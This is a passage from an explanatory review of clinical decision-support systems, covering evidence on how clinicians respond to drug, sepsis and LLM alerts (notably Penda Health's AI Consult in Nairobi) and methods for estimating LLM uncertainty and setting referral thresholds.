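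A physician can override an alert and still follow its advice, for example by prescribing both drugs and then ordering the blood tests that the alert suggested. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 interaction alerts on inpatient orders at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. Physicians overrode 6,551 of them, or 92%. The most common reasons they gave were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). If these reasons are true, physicians rejected the advice in about 37% of alerts. But a busy prescriber may pick whichever reason clears the screen fastest, so the hospital would have to check whether anyone did the monitoring.

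Clinicians accept some drug alerts much more readily than others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers, for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Clinicians accepted 63% of the warnings overall, but 96% in emergency care and 43% in rheumatology. Acceptance differed even more by patient history. Clinicians accepted 96% of the warnings (912 of 949) for patients who had not taken such a painkiller before, but 40% (567 of 1,412) for those who had.

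This looks more like judgment than fatigue, because clinicians who had stopped reading the alerts would have had no reason to be so selective. The judgment may still be wrong, since a patient who tolerated painkillers for a week could have a bleed after taking them for several months.

### Sepsis alerts

Two older studies of sepsis alerts show that a product's popularity is little evidence of its accuracy, and that it is hard to tell from clinicians' responses whether an alert helps. The sepsis model mentioned in the first section, with an area under the curve of 0.63, came from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic records. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 38,000 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the threshold they examined, it would have flagged 18% of admissions and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts would have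 been correct, so clinicians would have had good reason to ignore most of them. Epic has since revised the model so that hospitals can train it on their own patients.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, prompted clinicians to evaluate each alert and record whether they agreed. Henry and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Either figure could be reported as the adoption rate. In a companion study, Adams and colleagues (2022) found that patients with sepsis were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, by 3.3 percentage points after adjustment. The patients were not randomised, so the difference may partly reflect clinicians responding fastest when sepsis is obvious and easiest to treat, or when the ward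 is well staffed.

Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared deaths from sepsis before and after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a model called COMPOSER. Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower afterwards, but other things in the departments could also have changed over the same period.

### An emergency department where use fell

Some software shows its advice automatically, and some shows it only when the clinician opens it. With the second kind, logs can show high adherence even if few clinicians still look at the advice. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial of the second kind, published in *Nature Medicine*, which tested SHAKED, software that combines several LLMs. For four weeks, doctors in one unit of a busy emergency department could use SHAKED, while a parallel unit worked as usual. The trial followed 1,138 patients.

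Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. But doctors' use of the software fell from 68% to 30% of their cases over the study. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units.

Doctors also used the software less as a shift wore on. The odds that they would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance four hours later. The odds of use were almost three times as high for radiology consultations.

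Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That may explain the decline within a shift, although later hours may also bring more crowding or different patients. Fatigue can't easily explain the fall over four weeks, because shifts presumably didn't get longer from one week to the next. Doctors may have tried the software while it was new and then decided that they rarely needed its advice, which could be appropriate and still add nothing when they already had the right plan.

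### AI Consult, first as a button

The fullest record of how clinicians respond to an LLM in live care comes from Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer rather than a physician. Clinical officers complete a three-year diploma and a supervised internship, then diagnose and prescribe independently, often without a senior colleague to ask.

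Penda introduced the first version of its tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. Officers clicked a button in the electronic record to get written feedback on the case from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (47%) between July and September 2024.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these encounters, comparing the officer's notes before and after the advice. In 62% of them, the officer changed nothing in response. The reviewers considered the advice helpful in 86% of encounters, but in 362 cases the officer continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

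The reviewers also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 encounters. Officers adopted 25 of them fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48. Agweyu and colleagues compare this combined adoption rate of 58% with the 22% of beneficial recommendations that officers followed, and conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. If true, this would be a serious problem, since officers would be rejecting good advice more often than bad.

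The comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers audited the 37 outputs that reviewers had classed as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. In such cases, the harmful advice counted as adopted if the officer left the notes unchanged, whereas following beneficial advice required a change. Part of the gap may therefore reflect officers' tendency to change nothing. One reviewer also contributed 10 of the 37. Follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

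Some of the model's mistakes came from missing local context. It expanded "FGC", which the officers used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", and it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level. In a parallel study, officers said that advice unsuited to their setting had lowered their confidence in the tool. A few such mistakes may therefore have made officers less likely to follow much of the model's good advice.

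### Triggers and colours

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it ran without a click. In the design described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the record system calls the model whenever the officer finishes typing and leaves one of five fields: main complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications. The model receives everything written up to that point and returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

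| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the officer may open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical issue | A pop-up, which the officer must view and acknowledge |

Acknowledging a red alert doesn't commit the officer to anything. They can change the plan or carry on as before.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first tried calling the model when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, closing a red pop-up counted as leaving a field, so it triggered a new check of notes that the officer was still writing, and sometimes another pop-up. Penda added the green tick later because, without it, officers waited to see whether a warning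 was coming.

The colour shows how serious a problem the model has identified in the officer's work, not how likely the model is to be right. A rash that might be meningitis could get a red alert even when the model's assessment is quite uncertain, because missing meningitis can kill the patient, while a note that clearly lacks a follow-up date could get a yellow. Penda describes red alerts as cases with a high probability or severity of harm, but this refers to harm to the patient if the officer carries on. No part of the tool estimates how likely the model is to be mistaken.

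Penda set the thresholds between colours by defining each colour and giving examples in the prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with each case, rather than by using numerical cut-offs. Some examples made missing vital signs red, since an officer can hardly choose tests or a diagnosis without them. In early testing, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how the clinics worked too much, so Penda made the instructions more lenient. It made further changes after listening to officers, such as stopping the model from recommending tests the clinics didn't have.

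Independent physicians later rated a sample of visits without seeing the colours. In three of the four kinds of work they assessed, visits with a more severe final colour more often had a clinically meaningful error.

| Final colour | History | Investigations | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |

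The colours were informative, except about investigations. But the physicians found an error in a third of the treatment plans that had ended in green, so an officer who read the tick as approval would often have been wrong. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

### The "left in red" rate

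Penda tracked whether officers acted on the alerts using the "left-in-red" rate, the share of visits in which the last result in at least one category is still red. When an officer changes something after a red alert, the model runs again and will probably return yellow or green if the problem is gone.

At each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly chose half of the clinical officers to receive the tool. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, so Penda could calculate what the rate would have been without visible alerts.

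At the start the two rates were about the same, between 35% and 40%, so officers who received mandatory safety pop-ups left about as many problems in place as colleagues who received none. Penda's reviewers considered the red alerts generally sound, so good judgment doesn't seem to explain why officers left those problems in place. Some officers may not have seen the alerts in time. Korom's team watched officers at work and found that the model's responses had slowed badly because it was receiving so many requests at once. Other officers wrote their notes after the patient had already collected the medicine.

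Penda cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds, and from March 2025 it coached the officers. A respected colleague at each clinic showed others how to use the tool, and teaching sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Managers told officers their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. Managers also publicly recognised those who did well, and asked officers to write notes during the visit so that advice arrived before the patient left.

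The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% in the shadow group. Officers with the tool also began to avoid some problems before any alert appeared. The share of visits whose first result was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% without it.

The left-in-red rate measures adherence, so it falls just as much when an officer gives in to a mistaken alert as when an officer corrects a dangerous prescription. One officer complained that the tool marked injections red even after the officer had documented that the patient was vomiting everything and couldn't keep medicine down. An officer ranked against colleagues has a reason to switch to tablets anyway. By the end, the officers with the lowest rates left no visits in red, which could mean excellent care or complete deference. Because the model's only input is the record, an officer can sometimes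 also clear a red by writing a fuller note, without changing anything for the patient.

### The quality-improvement study

To find out whether care had improved, Korom and colleagues asked 108 physicians to rate the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits in the rollout. The physicians didn't know which officers had the tool. The full study covered 39,849 visits according to its abstract, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

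During the coaching period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Errors in taking the history fell most, by 32%. According to the paper, about 14 visits with the tool would prevent one treatment error. The improvement is worthwhile, but together these figures imply that the physicians still found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

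Before the coaching, errors fell by only 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and either reduction could have been due to chance. Korom and colleagues take the difference as evidence for active coaching. But Penda was also repairing the software in those early weeks, and officers were still learning to use it, so the improvement can't all be credited to the coaching. The reduction in investigation errors was also smaller during the coaching (10%) than before it (14%).

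The raters saw only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end. Some visits may have scored better because the officer wrote down a question that others had asked but not recorded. This matters most for the history, where the effect was largest. It matters less for prescriptions, because a wrong drug is an error whatever the length of the note, and raters did find fewer inappropriate prescriptions with the tool.

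Patients reported similar outcomes with and without the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those seen with it said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after a visit in which the officer had prescribed inappropriate medicine, perhaps because they were satisfied to receive a prescription, so patients' reports are a poor guide to the quality of treatment. Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

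Penda reviewed 12 safety reports, two of them about deaths, and found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. This was early in the rollout, when alerts did not display reliably, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. The other patient who died, a young adult with chest pain, was in the shadow-mode group, so the tool logged its red alerts but did not display them.

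OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Most of the other authors worked for Penda. The people who ran the study therefore had an interest in a favorable result, though the random assignment and blinded ratings limit how far this could have influenced the findings.

### The randomised trial

Four days after the rollout ended, a larger test funded by the Gates Foundation began at Penda's 16 clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51), and reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April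 and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level or emergency care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

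Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients seen with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 seen without it (2.0%). The crude odds ratio was about 1.08, slightly unfavourable to the tool. After adjustment for the clinic and the individual officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. Neither result is statistically significant.

The two can point in opposite directions if patients in the two groups went to different clinics. The trial randomised officers, not patients, and officers with the tool saw a much larger share of patients at some clinics than at others. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline, officers with the tool saw 90 and those without it saw 585.

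| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 failures in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 failures in 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 failures in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 failures in 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but it looks harmful in the combined results because most of its patients attended the clinic where more treatments fail. Adjustment in effect compares patients within each clinic. Something like this probably happened in the trial, but the paper doesn't give the failure rates for each clinic that would confirm it.

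The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it accounts for a real imbalance between clinics, but it is still compatible with no effect. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, and the interval makes an effect that large unlikely. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall result.

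The physicians' panel also rated notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a press release from an institution involved, presents this as better decisions. But the trial found no clear difference in specific decisions, such as whether officers used antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. Some of these groups were small, with only 315 feverish patients in the antibiotic comparison. The notes remain the main evidence for better decisions, but the tool directly prompts officers to improve those notes.

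There are several possible reasons why better notes did not produce clearly better outcomes. Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, says in the University of Birmingham release that many conditions in primary care get better by themselves, which leaves little for any tool to change. Detecting modest effects on hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the earlier study had ranked officers and coached them. Finally, about half of the network's officers had AI Consult during the rollout, until only days before the trial, so some of the control group had probably used it for months. If they had learned from it, as the earlier fall in first-time red results suggests, the trial would underestimate its effect.

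### What officers did with red alerts

The trial's most detailed evidence on adherence comes from 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed individually. The panel rated 49.4% of the outputs definitely safe and appropriate and another 42.4% mostly so, a total of 91.8%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Adherence was therefore about 20%, or about 77% if partial adherence counts.

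The paper's flow diagram links the quality of the advice to officers' responses, so it can show whether officers distinguished good advice from bad.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or unsafe | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) | 42 |

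Officers rejected unsafe advice nearly twice as often as safe advice, so they could distinguish the two to some extent. But they followed 25 of the 42 unsafe recommendations (60%) at least partly, close to the 58% in the review of the first version. They were as likely to follow advice in full when it was unsafe as when it was safe. With only 42 unsafe cases, these percentages are rough. Officers who followed unsafe advice in part may have left out the dangerous part, which the diagram can't show.

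The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified, which sounds alarming. The breakdown makes it less so.

| Officer's response | Judged justified | Judged unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 18 | 214 |

In more than two-thirds of the unjustified decisions, the officer followed part of the tool's recommendation. The panel seems to have expected officers to follow safe advice completely. Officers fully followed safe advice in 180 cases, and the panel judged the same number of full-adherence cases justified. Officers rejected 17 unsafe recommendations, and the panel judged 18 rejections justified. The diagram doesn't trace each case from beginning to end, so the similar counts could be a coincidence. If they aren't, the 71.6% figure adds little beyond the fact that the advice was usually sound and officers rarely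 followed all of it.

Some of those officers will have made a mistake that the tool correctly pointed out. Others may have left out a test because the patient couldn't afford it, or because they had ruled out the problem by examining the patient but hadn't written that down. The tool required officers to acknowledge a red alert but not to explain why they were going ahead, so the panel had only the notes to tell these cases apart.

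## Estimating uncertainty and choosing a threshold

The colours in AI Consult show how serious a problem might be, but not how likely the model is to be wrong about it. A system that could estimate its chance of error in each case would not have to give weak advice. It could abstain, giving no recommendation when its uncertainty exceeds a set limit, or refer the case to a person. Both options require a measure of uncertainty and a threshold.

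### Three reasons for uncertainty

Suppose software estimates that a patient with chest pain has a 30% chance of a heart attack within a month. The prediction may be uncertain because information is missing, such as the result of a blood test that nobody has done yet. It may reflect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limitations, for example if the patient has a condition that is rare in the training data. Or it may reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the case, meaning that 30 of every 100 patients like this one will have a heart attack and nobody can predict which ones.

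*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to prescribing. Uncertainty is aleatoric if several treatments have good evidence and the literature doesn't clearly favour one, and epistemic if the system was trained on too few similar cases. More training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric.

| Source of uncertainty | Does a further test help? | Does a second opinion help? |
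|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Yes, if it supplies the missing fact | Only if the reviewer knows the fact or asks for it |
| The model's lack of knowledge | Not reliably, because the model may misread the new result too | Yes, if the reviewer knows this kind of case |
| The case itself | No | No, although it may show which options are reasonable |

The boundaries can move. If someone invents a better blood test, part of what was aleatoric uncertainty becomes missing information.

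A system that can only answer or abstain treats all three alike. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) lets an LLM make a diagnosis, ask for more information or pass the case to a clinician. This revealed differences between models that were hidden when they could only answer or abstain. The cases were synthetic, and nobody had established which ones a clinician ought to receive, so the study shows how often models deferred but not whether they were right to do so.

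Developers can also train a model to recognise missing information. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes open LLMs trained to attach an uncertainty label and an explanation to each diagnosis.

### Calibrated probabilities

The most useful measure of uncertainty is a calibrated probability that the advice is right. LaRocco and colleagues cite earlier research showing that neural networks are systematically miscalibrated and that LLMs in particular are overconfident. A hospital can correct this with old cases whose outcomes it knows and which the developer did not use for training:

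1. Run the model on these cases and group its answers by the probability it gave them.
2. Count how many answers in each group were right.
3. Replace the model's figure with the observed one from then on.

If 880 of 1,000 answers with a stated probability of 95% were right, the hospital would treat future answers at 95% as 88%.

Recalibration corrects a model's confidence figures but doesn't help it distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. A model that assigns 84% confidence to every answer and is right 84% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its figures are useless for deciding which cases to refer.

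A calibrated average can also hide large differences between patients. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 cases involved a common form of a disease, where the model was right 95% of the time, and 200 involved a rare form, where it was right 60% of the time. The model was then right in 760 + 120 = 880 cases, but 88% understates its accuracy on the common form and greatly overstates it on the rare one. If the hospital then opens a specialist clinic and the rare form rises to 40% of cases, the model will be right only 81% of the time, although its output will still show 88%.

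### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately for the same task. If the models give similar answers, the developers treat the result as more certain.

*Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which five networks each estimate how much a patient would benefit from each treatment. For every treatment, the system divides the standard deviation of the five estimates by their average. It takes the largest of these ratios, compresses it to a scale from 0 to 1 and refers the case if the result exceeds 0.2. If the networks estimate a treatment's benefit at 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10, the ratio is 0.07. If they estimate 10, 14, 7, 12 and 7, the average is the same but the ratio is 0.31, which becomes 0.30 on the compressed scale, so the system refers the case.

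The system referred 13.1% of cases in a synthetic dataset and 39.9% in a dataset of ovarian cancer patients. Both tests used existing data and a pre-trained model in place of the expert, so no clinician reviewed the referrals. Qin and colleagues attribute the higher rate in ovarian cancer to genuine clinical uncertainty. But with only 469 patients to train on and 47 combinations of treatments, the networks may have disagreed because they had too few examples, and their disagreement alone can't show which explanation is right.

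An ensemble fails when its members make the same mistake. Five networks trained on records with the same bias can agree closely on a wrong answer. They may also agree about a kind of patient missing from all their training records.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of diagnoses instead of a single diagnosis. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the true diagnosis, such as 80% of the time, and uses past cases to work out how large the sets must be.

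Suppose a hospital has nine past cases with known diagnoses. The model gave the true diagnosis these probabilities, from highest to lowest:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

For a rate of 80% with *n* past cases, the threshold is the value at position 0.8 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, counting down from the highest. Here the threshold is the eighth value, 0.30. For each new patient, the system produces a set of every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30. If it gives appendicitis 0.50, diverticulitis 0.35 and pancreatitis 0.15, the set contains appendicitis and diverticulitis. If it gives appendicitis 0.85, the set contains only appendicitis. A hospital could accept sets with one diagnosis and refer the rest.

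The method doesn't need calibrated probabilities. With a poor model, the sets still contain the correct answer at the chosen rate, but they become too long to be useful. The method assumes that new and past patients are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same population, so that a new patient is no more likely than a past one to be an unusual case. If the hospital starts receiving sicker patients, or another hospital uses this hospital's threshold of 0.30, the guarantee no longer holds.

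The guarantee is also an average over all patients. If one patient in seven has a rare disease, the sets could include the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients with common diseases but only 20% of those with rare ones and still reach 80% overall. A set with a single diagnosis may be right less than 80% of the time, because longer sets may include the correct diagnosis more often and raise the average.

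*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) applied conformal prediction to LLMs that answer medical multiple-choice questions. With worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-14B answered 64% correctly, and its prediction sets contained 2.5 answers on average. When the researchers altered the questions to disrupt its performance, accuracy fell to 50% and the average set grew to 3.1 answers.

### Measures for language models

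The simplest way to measure an LLM's uncertainty is to ask it how confident it is, as a percentage. But the model generates this figure the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so the figure need not match how often the model is right.

Developers can also look at the probability the model gave each word it wrote. These probabilities depend on the wording as well as the diagnosis. If a model is equally likely to write "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction", each phrase gets about half the probability, although they mean the same thing. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) state in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that next-word probability is not pre-test probability (a patient's chance of having a disease before the test result is known).

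Another method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers, and group the answers by meaning. If four out of five runs give the same diagnosis, the agreement is 80%. This detects answers that vary by chance, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested models that are now old, and found that even the best of them, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident by this measure on problems they often got wrong. Smaller models were more overconfident.

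Developers can reduce repeated mistakes by asking a different model. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make mistakes on the same patients. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of cases.

| | Mistakes unrelated | Mistakes overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Models agree | 68% | 84% |
| Right when they agree | 94% | 86% |

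The models agree more often when their mistakes overlap, but their agreement is then weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Models from different companies may still have been trained on much the same medical text, so a hospital has to measure the overlap in mistakes on its own cases.

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared several of these measures in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. They used Qwen3.5-4B, an LLM small enough to run on a hospital's own computer, to question simulated patients, order tests and submit a diagnosis. The main test had 551 cases from MIRA-v2, a benchmark built from hospital records of seven common acute conditions. The model diagnosed 84% of the cases correctly.

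Qiu and colleagues also proposed their own measure, evidence sufficiency. Before the model submits its diagnosis, the software gives the same model the patient's history, examination and test results without the diagnosis or the reasoning, so that a persuasive argument can't affect the assessment. It then reads the probabilities the model assigns to five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient", and corrects them for the model's bias towards certain levels when it sees no evidence. The score is the average of the levels' values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), weighted by the corrected probabilities. If these are 10% for the middle level, 30% for the next and 60% for the highest, the score is 0.05 + 0.225 + 0.60 = 0.875.

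| Measure | Correct among the top-scoring half | Largest share of cases that is at least 98% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 89.8% | 0% |
| Agreement across five runs | 98.9% | 61.3% |
| Evidence sufficiency | 98.9% | 59.5% |

Evidence sufficiency did about as well as five-run agreement with roughly a fifth of the computation. When the researchers instead asked the model to write its assessment as a number between 0 and 1, it gave more than 60% of the cases either 1.0 or 0.95. No threshold can separate cases with identical scores, so the share of cases that met the 98% standard varied from 40% to 60% depending on how the software broke ties.

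### Offering the model a way out

A developer could skip these measures and let the LLM decline to answer. *When silence is safer*, a review of LLM abstention in healthcare, distinguishes uncertainty-driven abstention, in which the model withholds an answer because its confidence is low, from safety-driven abstention, in which it withholds information that could cause harm, however confident it is. The review found that most methods rely on a separate tool to decide when to abstain, that leading LLMs still do not reliably refuse inappropriate requests, and that few benchmarks test abstention in realistic medical situations.

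How often a model abstains depends heavily on the prompt. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Qwen3-14B chose to abstain on 22% of the questions when the prompt included no worked examples and on 1.3% when it did. Its accuracy with the examples was 62%, so it abstained on only a small fraction of the questions it couldn't answer.

*CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 LLMs on questions from which the researchers had removed the correct answer. GPT-5.2 abstained in more than half of cases when the option to abstain read "NA", but in only a quarter when it read "IDK", for "I don't know". When the only choices were one wrong answer and a request for assistance, the models asked for help 36% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected from random choice. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help.

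Accurate models don't necessarily abstain at the right time either. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), LLMs graded answers to clinical questions and could abstain. The two models that agreed most closely with physicians never did. A hospital that referred only abstentions would therefore refer none of these models' cases, even those they had graded wrongly.

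### Deriving the threshold

*When silence is safer* ends by treating abstention as a problem in decision theory. The simplest version uses the probability *p* that the advice is right, the loss *L* from wrong advice, and the loss *c* from referring the case to a person. It assumes that right advice causes no loss and, for now, that the reviewer is always right.

If the system advises, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it refers the case, the cost is *c*. It should advise only when

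(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*

Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives

*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

If wrong advice is 20 times as bad as a referral (*L* = 20, *c* = 1), the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. At *p* = 0.90, the expected loss from advising is 0.10 × 20 = 2, twice the loss from referring. At *p* = 0.98, it falls to 0.4, so advising is better.

| Cost of wrong advice, compared with a referral | Advise only if *p* exceeds |
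|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.50 |
| 5 times | 0.80 |
| 20 times | 0.95 |
| 100 times | 0.99 |

Different kinds of advice therefore need different thresholds. A wrong suggestion about a harmless rash may lead to little more than an unnecessary referral, while wrongly sending home a patient with a heart attack does far more harm. People have to weigh these harms, because no model can determine how many unnecessary referrals are acceptable to avoid one missed heart attack.

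The threshold falls if reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer is wrong with probability *e*, and each mistake also causes a loss of *L*, the expected loss from a referral is *c* + *eL* and the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/*L* − *e*. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the system should advise above 0.90 instead of 0.95.

In advisory mode, wrong advice does harm only if the clinician follows it. If clinicians catch 60% of wrong recommendations, the expected harm from each falls from 20 to 8, and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.875. If they catch only 10%, the expected harm is 18 and the threshold is 0.944. A hospital that lowers the threshold because it trusts clinicians to catch mistakes is relying on a catch rate that few hospitals have measured and that automation bias may make lower than expected.

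A cautious threshold can also make a model look more capable than it is. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared an LLM with intensive care specialists in predicting which patients would lose blood supply to part of the brain after a bleed. Among patients who developed this complication, the LLM rated fewer as low risk than the specialists did. But it was no better at distinguishing them from the other patients. It also rated fewer of the other patients as low risk, which would lead to more unnecessary monitoring.

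### The price of fewer errors

Raising the threshold makes the remaining advice more reliable but leaves more cases without advice. The MIRA-v2 results show this trade-off for evidence sufficiency. The 78% in the table is calculated from the paper's figures for computing cost.

| Share of cases the system accepts | Correct among accepted cases |
|---|---|
| 100% | 84% |
| About 78% | 95% |
| 59.5% | 98% |
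| 50% | 98.9% |

At 50%, the system accepts 3 of the model's 88 wrong diagnoses and sends the other 85 to a clinician, along with about 190 cases that the model diagnosed correctly.

The 95% in this table is an average over all accepted cases, whereas the threshold of 0.95 applies to each case. A group can average 95% even if many of its members fall well below that. Raising the share of cases accepted from 59.5% to 78% adds about 104 cases, of which the model diagnosed about 89 (86%) correctly. If wrong advice is 20 times as bad as a referral, accepting one of these added cases is on average about 2.9 times as bad as referring it, even though 95% of all accepted diagnoses are correct.

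The rule depends on the model's probabilities being calibrated. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to each of 1,000 answers, but only 85% are right. With a threshold of 0.95, the system gives all 1,000 answers, and the 150 mistakes produce a total loss of 3,000. Referring every case would have produced a loss of 1,000. If a model instead assigns 0.90 to answers that are right 99% of the time, the system refers every case and the hospital gains nothing from the model's accuracy. If a model never assigns a probability below 0.95, the rule has no effect, however carefully the hospital estimated *L* and *c*.

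LaRocco and colleagues argue that calibrated confidence, with a limit below which the software must stop, is a minimum condition for letting AI prescribe on its own. Most of the 136 US prescribers they surveyed would not permit autonomous prescribing without it. They also cite a 2021 finding that four widely cited medical models already in use had no way to abstain.

### Learning to defer

A threshold on the model's confidence does not account for how good the reviewer is. Suppose half of a hospital's cases are type A and half are type B.

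| | AI correct | Clinician correct |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 90% | 95% |
| Type B | 70% | 60% |

A system with a threshold of 0.80 would keep type A cases and refer type B. It would average 75%, less than the AI alone (80%) or the clinician alone (77.5%). Referring type A and keeping type B would average 82.5%. The cases the AI is least certain about are sometimes even harder for people, and referring them then makes the result worse.

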